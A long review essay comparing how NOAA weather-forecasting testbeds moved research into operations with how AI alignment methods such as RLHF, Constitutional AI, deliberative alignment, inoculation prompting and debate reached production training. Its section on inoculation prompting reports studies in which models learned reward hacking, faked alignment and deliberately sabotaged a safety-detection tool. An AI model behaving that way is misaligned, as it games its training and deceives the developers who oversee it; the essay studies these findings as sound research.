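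They also suggested measuring how quickly a forecasting service takes up new methods and discontinues outdated ones. Counting discontinued methods would help show whether a new tool replaced an old one or only added to what forecasters have to consult and programmers have to maintain. When CONU displaced GUNA, for example, forecasters had changed how they worked. The hurricane testbed's published totals count the methods that centres installed but not the tools those methods replaced.

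Another suggestion was to use readiness levels, numbered grades of how close a technique is to routine use. These would let a testbed report progress on a method that was not yet ready for a decision.

### The first decade's results

*Joint Hurricane Testbed*, by Murillo, Jiing and Landsea, reports that the testbed had supported 74 projects by early 2012, of which 62 were complete and 12 had just started. Forecasting centres had accepted 39.5 of the completed projects, rejected 6 and deferred decisions on 9.5. The half-projects presumably arose when a centre accepted only part of a project.

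Those three categories add up to 55, seven short of 62. The missing seven were almost certainly fifth-round projects awaiting a decision. Rappaport and colleagues classified all 50 projects from the first four rounds as either implemented or not accepted. That leaves only five decisions for the fifth round's 12 projects, and Murillo and colleagues expected the final decisions on that round in March 2012. Landsea and Murillo's 2014 totals include pending decisions, and they do add up.

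The National Hurricane Center's *JHT Highlights*, a log of the testbed's work, includes the first decisions on each round.

| Round | Projects funded | Accepted | Deferred | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2001) | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (2003) | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 (2005) | 15 | 11.5 | 3.5 | None listed |
| 4 (2007) | 10 | 3 | 6 | None listed |
| 5 (2009) | 12 | 7 | 1 | None listed |

A few projects have no decision in the log, including three from the fifth round that were still awaiting one. In their first decisions, centres seldom rejected a project and more often asked for another season of tests. Some deferred projects later succeeded. The first decisions on rounds one to four accepted 30.5 projects, but Rappaport and colleagues eventually counted 35 as implemented.

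By early 2012, centres had accepted 72% of the projects they had decided on, but most of the accepted methods brought small improvements. In mid-2010, Rappaport and colleagues asked 12 current and former hurricane forecasters to rate the 50 projects from the first four rounds. A score of 3 meant a transformational advance, 2 a significant one and 1 a minor benefit. A project scored 0 if the centre had not accepted it or it had brought no net benefit. The 50 projects averaged 0.9, and the 35 that centres had implemented averaged 1.3. Among the implemented projects, the wind speed probabilities scored highest, at 2.2, and the lowest score was 0.3.

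The forecasters rated the testbed as a whole 2.2, far higher than they rated the average project. They may have been thinking of its few big successes, or of many small gains added together. They may also have been generous because they worked alongside the people who ran it. The testbed's director and a co-chair of its steering committee co-wrote the survey.

The acceptance rate does not show how much the testbed increased adoption, because there was no comparison group. The committee had selected projects for their readiness, so some might have reached forecasters anyway. Before the testbed existed, for example, forecasters had already requested the wind speed probabilities, and the project had outside funding. A fairer test would follow proposals that narrowly missed funding and count how many came into use by another route.

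Trends in forecast accuracy do not settle the question either. The centre's track forecasts in 2008 were its best yet, but by Jiing's figures, three-day track errors had already fallen by about half between 1970 and 2000, before the testbed opened. Jiing judged that forecasts of storm strength had not improved by 2009, although rapid changes in strength were among the forecasters' highest priorities and the centre had adopted several testbed projects on forecasting strength.

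## Have testbeds closed the gap in weather forecasting?

By 2018, NOAA had a dozen testbeds for subjects ranging from aviation to space weather. *What Does a Successful NOAA Testbed Look Like from an Operational Perspective?* (Lapenta, 2018) notes that each worked differently but all had the same purpose. The testbeds have brought useful tools to forecasters and caught serious faults in new models, but they have only partly closed the gap between research and operations. NOAA's reviews from 2014 to 2019 found projects stalling for many of the reasons that the National Research Council board had given in 2000, and NOAA's newest regional model took about ten years to reach forecasters.

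### Trial forecasts in Oklahoma

The Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, shares a building with the Weather Service's Storm Prediction Center and NOAA's National Severe Storms Laboratory. The center issues national forecasts of tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, and the laboratory studies them. According to *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*, the testbed has held a joint experiment at the height of the severe weather season every year since 2000.

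For about five weeks, forecasters and researchers use experimental models to make trial forecasts of the coming days' storms, then compare the models with the weather that follows. In some comparisons, participants rate each forecast from 1 to 10 without knowing which model produced it, so a model's reputation or a developer's loyalty to it can't affect the score. NOAA's *2019 TBPG Workshop Summary* reports that 44 Weather Service forecasters and 115 developers, researchers, students and managers took part in the six experiments the testbed held in a year, along with some emergency managers and broadcasters.

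Many institutions bring their own models, and when two models differ in a dozen ways, it is hard to tell why one does better. In 2016 the organisers therefore began to combine the contributions in a coordinated ensemble. Clark, Jirak and colleagues, in *The Community Leveraged Unified Ensemble (CLUE) in the 2016 NOAA/Hazardous Weather Testbed*, called this an unprecedented effort to guide NOAA's modelling. For the 2017 experiment, all the groups agreed on common specifications, including grid spacing and the size of the area covered, according to *The Community Leveraged Unified Ensemble in the 2017 NOAA Hazardous Weather Testbed*.

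One tool that came out of this work is an ensemble of storm forecasts. A model with grid points about 3 kilometres apart can simulate individual thunderstorms, but a single run may put a storm in the wrong county. The testbed first tried an ensemble of such models in real time in 2007. The Storm Prediction Center later built its own experimental ensemble, which became popular with forecasters. *The High-Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) System and Applications for Aviation Forecasting* (Pyle and Manikin, 2018) describes the second version of HREF as a way of getting that ensemble into operations. According to *The High Resolution Ensemble Forecast (HREF) system*, this version went into service in November 2017, ten years after the first trial, and was the national centres' first operational ensemble of this kind. The testbed was only partly responsible, because the forecasters who wanted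 the tool had also built the experimental version.

### Readiness levels and transition plans

The 2000 study recommended that NOAA plan its transfers from research to operations. NOAA later issued an administrative order on these transfers (Kondragunta, Cortinas and colleagues, 2018, *Best Practices in Weather Research Transition to Operations in NOAA*). It also adopted nine readiness levels. At level 8, a system is finished, tested and documented, and only needs to be handed over. At level 9, an operational centre uses it routinely.

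The order requires a written transition plan for any project that researchers intend to move into use, even after their grant ends. The plan is a "handshake" between the researchers and the organisation that will receive the work, and is not legally binding. A plan written too late gives future users little influence on the design, and one written too early may lead the receiving office to prepare for something that never arrives.

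These rules did not settle what counted as finished. Some researchers considered a product operational once forecasters could open it on a web page, while the Weather Service might not until it worked inside AWIPS, the forecasters' main workstation software. NOAA reported that EMC often received projects labelled level 8 that still needed substantial work. Level 9 caused a different problem because it depends on money and computer capacity at the receiving centre, so researchers cannot reach it by improving their method. NOAA's research office also has no authority over the Weather Service. Participants in the 2019 workshop therefore advised against promising level 9 in a plan unless the receiving centre had already secured the money and computer capacity.

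The Operations Proving Ground tests a different aspect of readiness, which is whether a new tool overloads forecasters or distracts them from the weather. *Using a Collaborative Testbed-Proving Ground Paradigm for Bridging Research to Operations* (Runk and Gravelle, 2014) describes evaluations in which forecasters use the tool through a full production cycle.

### Why projects still stalled

In 2014, NOAA compared nine projects in ecological forecasting, which predicts events such as blooms of toxic algae. Some had reached operational use, while others had stalled or failed. NOAA never published the study, but *Making Ecological Forecasts Operational* (Brown, 2019) lists its lessons. The first was to identify as early as possible which group would run the product. Projects also needed early contact with users, secure funding, data for checking the forecasts, and a plan for the product's whole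 life, including its termination. Nine projects are too few to rank these factors, and Brown does not report how many of the failed projects lacked a group to run the product.

Staff at the 2019 workshop described the same problem across NOAA's testbeds. A Weather Service office might confirm that it needed a technology and support a test, then have few resources to install it when the test succeeded. Priorities could also change during a two- or three-year grant, so a useful tool might not be adopted. One group at a November 2017 workshop for academics and NOAA staff pointed to five systems for checking aviation forecasts. All five had reached level 8 and then stopped for lack of money, according to *Weather Ready Nation*, a report by UCAR, the university consortium that helped organise the workshop.

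Computing was another recurring cause of failed transitions. The 2019 participants attributed many failures to "infrastructural plumbing issues" rather than flaws in the science. University researchers said access to NOAA's computers ranged from extremely difficult to impossible, and one example cited in 2017 was a wait of about a year for an account. Part of the code for HWRF, NOAA's hurricane model at the time, ran only on NOAA machines, so a researcher without an account could not test a change to it.

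Researchers who did get access could be very productive. Robert Fovell, of the University at Albany, told the 2017 workshop that a team new to HWRF found a serious flaw in it within a week. The team had help from the Developmental Testbed Center, which supports outside users of operational models, and NOAA adopted a fix the team contributed.

The 2019 workshop also produced a rare estimate of how much a shared model helps. For HWRF and the ocean-wave model WAVEWATCH III, researchers did most of their work in the same model that forecasters used, and the final transfer typically took less than a year. Bringing in a model that was new to operations typically took five years. Some of that difference must arise because upgrading a model is easier than replacing one. Still, the estimate fits what happened in the 1990s, when most academics worked on MM5 while the Weather Service ran Eta.

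The two communities' incentives had changed little. Academics at the 2017 workshop said they needed publications to advance and could not work for free. Tom Auligne, who directed a centre for using satellite data in forecasts, said that researchers often try an algorithm in something close to a toy model and publish "encouraging results", but nobody then tests it in realistic conditions.

NOAA had also made it hard to end a project. It generally counted projects as successes if they completed the transition, and participants in 2019 worried that this led funders to choose safe projects. They also said that people were afraid to admit when research could not work in operations, and that some prototypes kept receiving research money after NOAA had decided against using them. They recommended an accepted way to stop such projects and record what the researchers had learned.

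NOAA's funding of the testbeds added to these difficulties. In 2017 NOAA offered about $2 million every two years for projects at the hurricane, hazardous-weather and rainfall testbeds, and its separate Joint Technology Transfer Initiative paid for moving applied research towards operations. By 2019, project money had grown quickly, but funding for the testbeds' own staff, computers and space, for which they had no base budget, had stayed roughly flat. More projects therefore competed for the same people, and at the hurricane testbed almost every project needed extra time.

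Both workshops collected opinions, many from people who stood to gain from larger budgets. But participants criticised their own habits as well as their funding. Hendrik Tolman, a senior Weather Service adviser, reviewed earlier recommendations made for EMC in 2000 and concluded that NOAA had generally carried them out by 2017.

### The Rapid Refresh Forecast System

NOAA wanted to replace most of its regional models with the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), a single system covering North America on a 3-kilometre grid. The models to be replaced included HRRR, the hourly model that forecasters relied on for thunderstorms. Work on RRFS began soon after 2016, when NOAA chose FV3 as the core, or air-motion component, of its next generation of models.

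The Hazardous Weather Testbed began evaluating storm forecasts from FV3 in 2017. *Mitigation Efforts to Address Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS) v1 Dynamical Core* (Carley, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) reports that the forecasts in the first two years were reasonable but clearly worse than HRRR's, largely because they predicted too many storms and made them too intense. Later measurements found that the larger storms in RRFS covered about twice the area of those in HRRR. Developers tried 13 changes to the model and kept five, but none fixed the problem.

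To find the cause, researchers simulated lines of thunderstorms with very simple physics in FV3 and in two established models. FV3 still produced broader storms and more heavy rain. They traced this to where the core stores the wind within each grid cell. FV3's arrangement represents rotating air well, but has only about half the effective resolution for air flowing together or apart, the motion that feeds a storm. Developers must then apply strong damping to keep the calculation stable, and the damping makes the rising air wider and too efficient at producing rain.

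In the testbed's 2023 experiment, a version of the model with a different core, MPAS, did considerably better, even though it used RRFS's starting conditions and similar physics. Carley and colleagues estimated that repairing FV3 for this purpose would take about five years and $14.2 million, with no guarantee of success, while switching to MPAS would take about three and a half years and $9 million. They recommended releasing the first version of RRFS with FV3, probably alongside HRRR, and using MPAS for the second version.

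Many of these researchers had developed or tested RRFS, so they had some reason to blame a component that another group had built. NOAA's Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, where the main experts on FV3 work, did not respond to a request to review their paper. The lab had helped look for a solution, but its staff were busy and preferred to work in their own model and share the results. The case is still strong, because the simplified simulations and the MPAS trial point to the same cause by different methods.

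The fault had appeared in the testbed about five years before this recommendation, but the testbed had no power to choose the core. There were also reasons not to change course at once. In 2016, MPAS had needed twice as much computing as FV3, and the testbed could not try a complete RRFS prototype until 2022. Its ratings were close to those of the existing models that year but worse in 2023. The spring of 2023 had many days with weak winds aloft and no strong weather system to organise the storms, the conditions in which FV3 performs worst.

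RRFS's release date slipped repeatedly. In August 2023, Pyle (2023), a modeller at the National Weather Service, expected it to move from late 2024 into 2025. The Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model* (2025) gave early 2026. The Environmental Modeling Center ran the official evaluation from 14 April to 30 June 2025, and by December its *RRFS/REFS v1.0 Official Evaluation* (2025) listed April 2026. The date then moved to 31 August and later to 6 October, and RRFS went into service on 3 November 2026.

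Some of the delay was useful. Evaluators had noticed that the model made the Great Salt Lake too large and the air over deserts too moist, which matters for forecasts of fire danger. Developers used the extra time to correct both errors (Pyle, 2026, *RRFS/REFS Webinar*). But meanwhile, forecasters were using models that NOAA had stopped improving. HRRR last had a major upgrade in December 2020, and NAM, one of the models RRFS replaced, last had one in 2017.

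In the 2025 evaluation, the new system was about as accurate as the existing models for most purposes. It was good at placing dangerous storms and at identifying heavy rain up to three days ahead, but it still made some storms too intense. In the testbed's 2026 blind ratings of first-day forecasts, the summary scores for the new ensemble and for HREF, which it replaced, were all between 5.9 and 6.2 out of 10.

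NOAA (2026) quoted the Weather Service's director, who called RRFS the biggest improvement to its regional models in years. The evaluation supports that claim better for coverage than for accuracy. Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico gained more frequent detailed forecasts, the model added smoke and dust, and staff had fewer systems to maintain. NOAA's announcement also gave a forecast range of seven days, but the technical notice for users, the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026), lists a maximum of 84 hours.

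The Weather Service did not retire HRRR, but it hopes to replace it with an MPAS version of RRFS, possibly in 2028. Retiring NAM affected pilots. The Weather Service withdrew its text-based tables of winds and temperatures aloft because NAM had supplied their data, according to AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026).

### Machine-learned models

Models that learn from past weather came into operational use much faster. They learn from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, instead of solving the equations of physics. Training is expensive, but a trained model can produce a forecast in minutes. In 2023, the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind published GraphCast. DeepMind reported that GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's main physics-based model on about 90% of the measures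 it tested.

ECMWF began running outside models on its own data and built a model of its own, AIFS. It put AIFS into operation in February 2025, reporting gains of up to 20% over its physics-based model on some measures. It added an ensemble version that July. In December 2025, about two years after DeepMind published GraphCast, NOAA launched a global model adapted from it. NOAA's model improved many large-scale forecasts but was worse at predicting hurricane strength. NOAA also combined AI and physics-based forecasts in a 62-member ensemble, as described in ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

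These models avoided several of the old obstacles. ECMWF had published a consistent record of past weather, so companies could train on it and compare their results with a leading operational model before any forecasting centre was involved. Once trained, the models took little computing to run in parallel with existing ones. ECMWF and NOAA also added them to their existing models, so a weakness such as poor forecasts of hurricane strength did not have to delay their release. RRFS was harder to introduce because it was meant to replace other NOAA models.

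Companies now take part in testbed experiments too. OpenSnow's *StormNet ranks first outperforming Google and other models* reports that in the 2026 spring experiment, the company's severe-weather model received the highest ratings for forecasts three to seven days ahead. This is the company's own account, and a high rating does not mean the Weather Service will adopt the model.

### Testbeds or better computers?

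Testbeds probably explain little of the long-term rise in forecast accuracy. Hurricane track forecasts were already improving before the first testbed opened, and the recent machine learning gains came from a new kind of model and a large public archive. There is no comparison group to show how much the testbeds added, just as there is none for the hurricane testbed.

But more computing power alone would not have solved the problems that the testbeds worked on. A faster computer does not make anyone responsible for a new tool or show whether forecasters can use it during a storm. It would not have fixed RRFS either, since FV3's storms were still too large when researchers halved the grid spacing to 1.5 kilometres in simplified tests.

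The evidence is strongest for letting researchers work on the model that forecasters use, because this practice has a plausible mechanism and is associated with a large difference in transfer times. There is also good evidence for testing new and existing systems side by side, with blind ratings from forecasters, since this revealed the fault in RRFS years before release. According to all the reviews, a project needs an owner with money to run the result, but none of them measures how much this raises the project's chances.

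The evidence for readiness levels and transition plans is weaker. They can bring researchers and forecasters together early, but in 2019 many NOAA staff still needed training in both, and a small group of contacts handled most of the plans.

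## Which alignment methods have entered production training, and how?

NOAA's reviewers could check which projects had reached forecasters because a public agency issues the forecasts. AI developers don't publish a comparable list of the alignment methods they use in production, but their papers and announcements show how a few methods went from first experiment to released model. Four well-documented examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback, Constitutional AI, deliberative alignment and inoculation prompting. Debate, which researchers have studied since 2018, is a useful comparison because no developer is publicly known to train its released models with it.

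### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and nobody knows how to write a program that scores helpfulness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind (2017) learned the score from people's choices. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip. A separate neural network, called the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to get high scores from the reward model. About 900 choices, less than an hour's work for one person, were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

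In 2017 there was no chatbot to use this method on. OpenAI tried it on its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and on summarization in 2020, then used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They also ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt at a time, and the reward model learned from every pair in each ranking.

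The reward model gives an answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). If a contractor preferred answer *a* to answer *b*, the loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

where σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)) turns a difference in scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers *a*. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If *a* scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

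Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) ) ] + γ E[ log π(*z*) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a copy saved before reinforcement learning began, *z* is a passage of pretraining text, and E means an average. The β term penalizes the model for drifting away from the saved copy. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people ranked, so without a penalty the language model could drift towards strange, badly written text that still gets a high score.

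After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To counter this, the team added the γ term, which mixes in updates from pretraining text so that the model keeps practicing predicting ordinary writing while it learns to produce answers the contractors prefer. This reduced the declines on all the affected tests, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some. Increasing β was simpler but worked less well, because it lowered the reward much more and never fully restored the reading scores.

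Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The two stages of fine-tuning for the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Leike's higher guess of 5% to 20% also covered staff and human feedback. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its commercial service in January 2022, after customers had tried it for more than a year. It trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method that November.

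Other developers adopted the approach, and it was still in use years later. Kutasov and colleagues found a limit to the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic uses for this purpose. They wanted training examples of an AI behaving well in ethical dilemmas. Keeping only the answers that another language model judged acceptable reduced Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in tests only from 22% to 15%. Selecting answers by the preference model's score worked even less well. They attribute this to the preference model being poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

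### Constitutional AI

Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and people have to read a lot of harmful text to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., December 2022) introduced Anthropic's method of having a model do much of the judging instead.

The method has two phases. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, and Anthropic trained a preference model on both kinds. The rest was ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, so Anthropic could keep most of its existing training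 system and change the source of some labels. The method mainly required extra computation for the critiques, rewrites and comparisons.

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, three months after the paper, and said it had used the method. In May it published the principles, which were then a list of short instructions. The current version, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is far more detailed, and Anthropic says in the preface that it plays "a crucial role in our training process".

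The method has therefore changed a good deal, though it keeps its name and the rewriting step. In one of the newer techniques that Kutasov and colleagues describe, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. Claude drafts a reply, then rereads the conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit it better. A model trained on the finished conversations misbehaved in about 1% of test dilemmas, compared with 19% without the final rewrite. The dataset's 3 million tokens worked as well as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas written to resemble the test.

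### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the developer's policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). A model trained on labelled examples has to infer the policy from the examples instead.

OpenAI's researchers started with a reasoning model that had no safety training. For each test request, they put the relevant part of the company's safety policy in the prompt and had the model reason about it and answer. A second model, also given the policy, selected the good attempts. The researchers then deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the first model on the remaining text, so that it learned to recall and apply the rules without having them in the prompt. Next they used reinforcement learning, again with a judge model that had the policy. This time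 they gave the judge only the answers and not the reasoning, because rewarding good-looking reasoning could train a model to produce deceptive reasoning.

The method needed no human-written answers, but it did need a written policy precise enough for a model to apply, and the finished model uses some computing power to reason about the policy each time it gets a sensitive request. A model that resists more attempts to get around its rules usually also refuses more harmless requests, but OpenAI reported that o1, its first reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on both measures.

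The paper itself states that OpenAI used this method to train its o-series models. The full version of o1 came out about two weeks before the paper. In August 2025, OpenAI's model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models also listed the method.

Anthropic has used a similar technique. Kutasov and colleagues generated answers with extra instructions in the prompt, then removed the instructions before training Claude Sonnet 4 on the answers. The model's misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%, compared with 15% when it was trained on answers generated without the instructions. The better answers tended to include explicit reasoning about ethics. These results come from different models and tests, but they give some reason to think the basic technique works outside the company that named it.

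### Inoculation prompting

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing the task. A coding model might do this by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly in one way can make it behave badly in others. A model they fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. It mostly disappeared from their tests when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a class, which suggested that the model was learning from what the code implied about its author as well as from the code itself.

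Two teams published a method based on this idea in October 2025, both in papers called *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who named the method, worked mostly outside AI companies, at places such as University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit research group. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and their team included two Anthropic employees.

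Inoculation changes the prompts used in training. Suppose a prompt *x* comes with a bad answer *y*. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers −log π(*y*|*x*), which makes the model more likely to give the bad answer when nobody has asked for it. The developer instead adds a request for the bad behaviour to make a new prompt *x*′, and lowers −log π(*y*|*x*′). A model that follows instructions is already fairly likely to give a bad answer on request, so the loss starts lower, and reducing it requires less change to the model's character. The developer leaves the request out when people use the model.

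Tan and colleagues showed the effect with a harmless example. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. On three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding a single line to the training prompts telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant removed most of the misalignment. A control prompt about writing code, which did not mention the flaws, did nothing, so the benefit depended on naming the bad behaviour.

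Wichers and colleagues trained a small model entirely on cheating solutions to coding problems. With two of their four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions after training than before, probably because it learned Python and instruction-following from the examples without learning to cheat. The wording of the prompt could matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour before training. In four cases, the strength of this effect correlated with how well the prompt inoculated the model, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth case, no prompt brought out any cheating, so the rule could not help choose one.

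#### The test in production environments

Both October papers fine-tuned models on fixed examples. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the method with reinforcement learning in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study published in November. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real Claude models.

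The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that after the model learned to cheat, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks.

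Telling the model in its training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, while the rate of reward hacking stayed above 99%. Prompts that forbade cheating led to more misalignment. Because the method changed only what else the model learned from cheating, a developer that wants a model that codes without cheating still has to repair the training environments.

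This was closer to production than most published alignment experiments, but unlike in an ordinary production run, the researchers chose environments they knew to be vulnerable and told the model how to exploit them. The result shows that the method can work when cheating is almost universal. It is weaker evidence about a normal run, in which the developer has fixed most of the loopholes.

Anthropic said it already used inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop in case some cheating went unnoticed. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, add that Claude's constitution explicitly includes the technique. Neither source specifies which models were involved, how the prompts are worded or what share of environments contain them. On the scale of adoption, inoculation prompting has reached at least use in a released model, and probably standard use.

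The method takes little work, since a developer only adds a few sentences to some prompts. But permission to cheat can make a model learn to cheat sooner. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, such permission sometimes made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the benefit sometimes shrank as training went on. The developer must also know in advance what kind of bad behaviour to name.

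#### What outside tests found

Two groups have tried to reproduce the result with open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, made the earlier attempt in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and found no measurable benefit. The prompt that asked the model to cheat even had the highest average rate of misalignment. But in a discussion of their post, they agreed with a reader that this was hard to interpret, because misalignment was rare on most of their tests and the margins of error were wide.

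Jose and Stastny studied a stronger effect. They gave 103 coding problems incorrect test cases, so that a correct program would fail and a model had to cheat to pass. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, learned to cheat in nearly every attempt and became broadly misaligned. When they told the model in a prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour, its misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. They averaged five training runs for each condition, which matters because the runs varied considerably. This is good evidence that the effect occurs outside Anthropic, although it comes from one model and one deliberately broken environment.

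The method is weaker against subtle cheating. Most earlier experiments used crude cheating, but *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) tested subtler examples, such as a program that looks reasonable but quietly falls back on stored answers when it fails. A general request to cheat did little to prevent misalignment, and only a long prompt similar to the one used to create the examples worked. If cheating in production training is equally subtle, developers may need to understand it in detail before they can inoculate against it. However, these experiments used fixed examples, while Anthropic's result came from reinforcement learning.

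Inoculation may also hide some misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models passed the usual tests but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if its meaning was innocent or the opposite. Training a model on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning reduced the problem in the experiments but did not remove it. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so its models may be less affected. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* traces part of the problem to putting the same prompt on all the training data, which leaves it unclear when the permission applies. This can also make good behavior depend on a prompt that users will never type.

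Proposed replacements include *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which puts the unwanted learning in a component that the developer removes before release. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested teaching the permission earlier, through alignment midtraining, and found that this did not outperform the ordinary prompt.

Most of this public testing came after Anthropic said it was using the method. A weather service would normally want such results before putting a new model into operation. Anthropic may have run similar tests privately, and it does not rely on the prompt alone. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a later Anthropic study that shares an author with Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), concluded that laboratories also need to attack their own training environments to find loopholes and monitor what models do in them.

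### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge well on their own. Two systems argue for different answers, a human judge decides which made the more truthful and useful case, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so both systems learn to be honest.

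The proposal has a mathematical basis in a result about a judge who can do only a limited amount of checking. A single adviser can convince this judge of the answer to any problem in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. Debate between perfect players reaches a larger class, PSPACE, which includes questions such as whether a player can force a win in certain complex games. A full proof of a forced win would have to cover every possible reply, but in a debate the opponent picks the reply that looks most damaging, and the judge has to follow only that line of play. The result assumes that both sides play perfectly, which no one can guarantee for trained models.

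In a small experiment on debate, a program acting as judge had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) later tested debate with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for model judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. But the researchers made the debaters more persuasive mostly by generating several arguments and picking the best, so the experiment did not test whether training through debate makes a model honest.

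Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, found more mixed results in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat a setup in which a single AI argued for an answer assigned to it. Its advantage over the judge answering alone depended on the task and was clearest when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

Research on debate continues, including at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving became chief scientist, but there is still no public sign that debate is a standard part of production training. Anthropic's 2026 summary of how it aligns Claude lists documents about good behaviour, example conversations and reinforcement learning environments, and does not mention debate. A simpler related method, which uses one critic and no opponent, has come closer. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's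 answers find errors in code, and said it was starting to build such models into its labelling process.

### How the routes compare

| Method | First paper | First publicly known use | Where its developers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | June 2017 | InstructGPT, default from January 2022 | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | Claude, March 2023 | Anthropic |
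| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | o1, December 2024 | OpenAI |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | Claude, disclosed November 2025 | Outside groups and Anthropic |
| Debate | May 2018 | None | OpenAI |

The delay fell from more than four years to a few weeks or less, but this does not show that developers became that much faster at judging new methods. Part of the delay for human feedback came from the lack of a suitable product, since GPT-3 did not exist until 2020. The later dates also depend on when companies chose to publish. OpenAI had finished training o1 before it described deliberative alignment, so it is unknown how long the method was in development.

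Some of the change is probably real, because human feedback made the later methods easier to introduce. It required a new training system, with reward models, paid raters and reinforcement learning on a large language model. Constitutional AI changed the source of the labels in that system. Deliberative alignment changed the examples and the information given to the judge, and inoculation prompting changed a few lines of text. NOAA staff likewise found it much quicker to upgrade a shared weather model than to introduce a new one. Debate would need more new components, including two competing models and a judge good enough to reward the honest one.

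Each adopted method also helped with something the developer already needed. Human feedback made GPT-3 easier to use, and Constitutional AI reduced the need for human labels. Deliberative alignment reduced needless refusals, and inoculation prompting limited the harm from loopholes that Anthropic could not find. Debate is most useful when people can no longer check a model's work. Until then, a developer can often use tests or expert raters instead.

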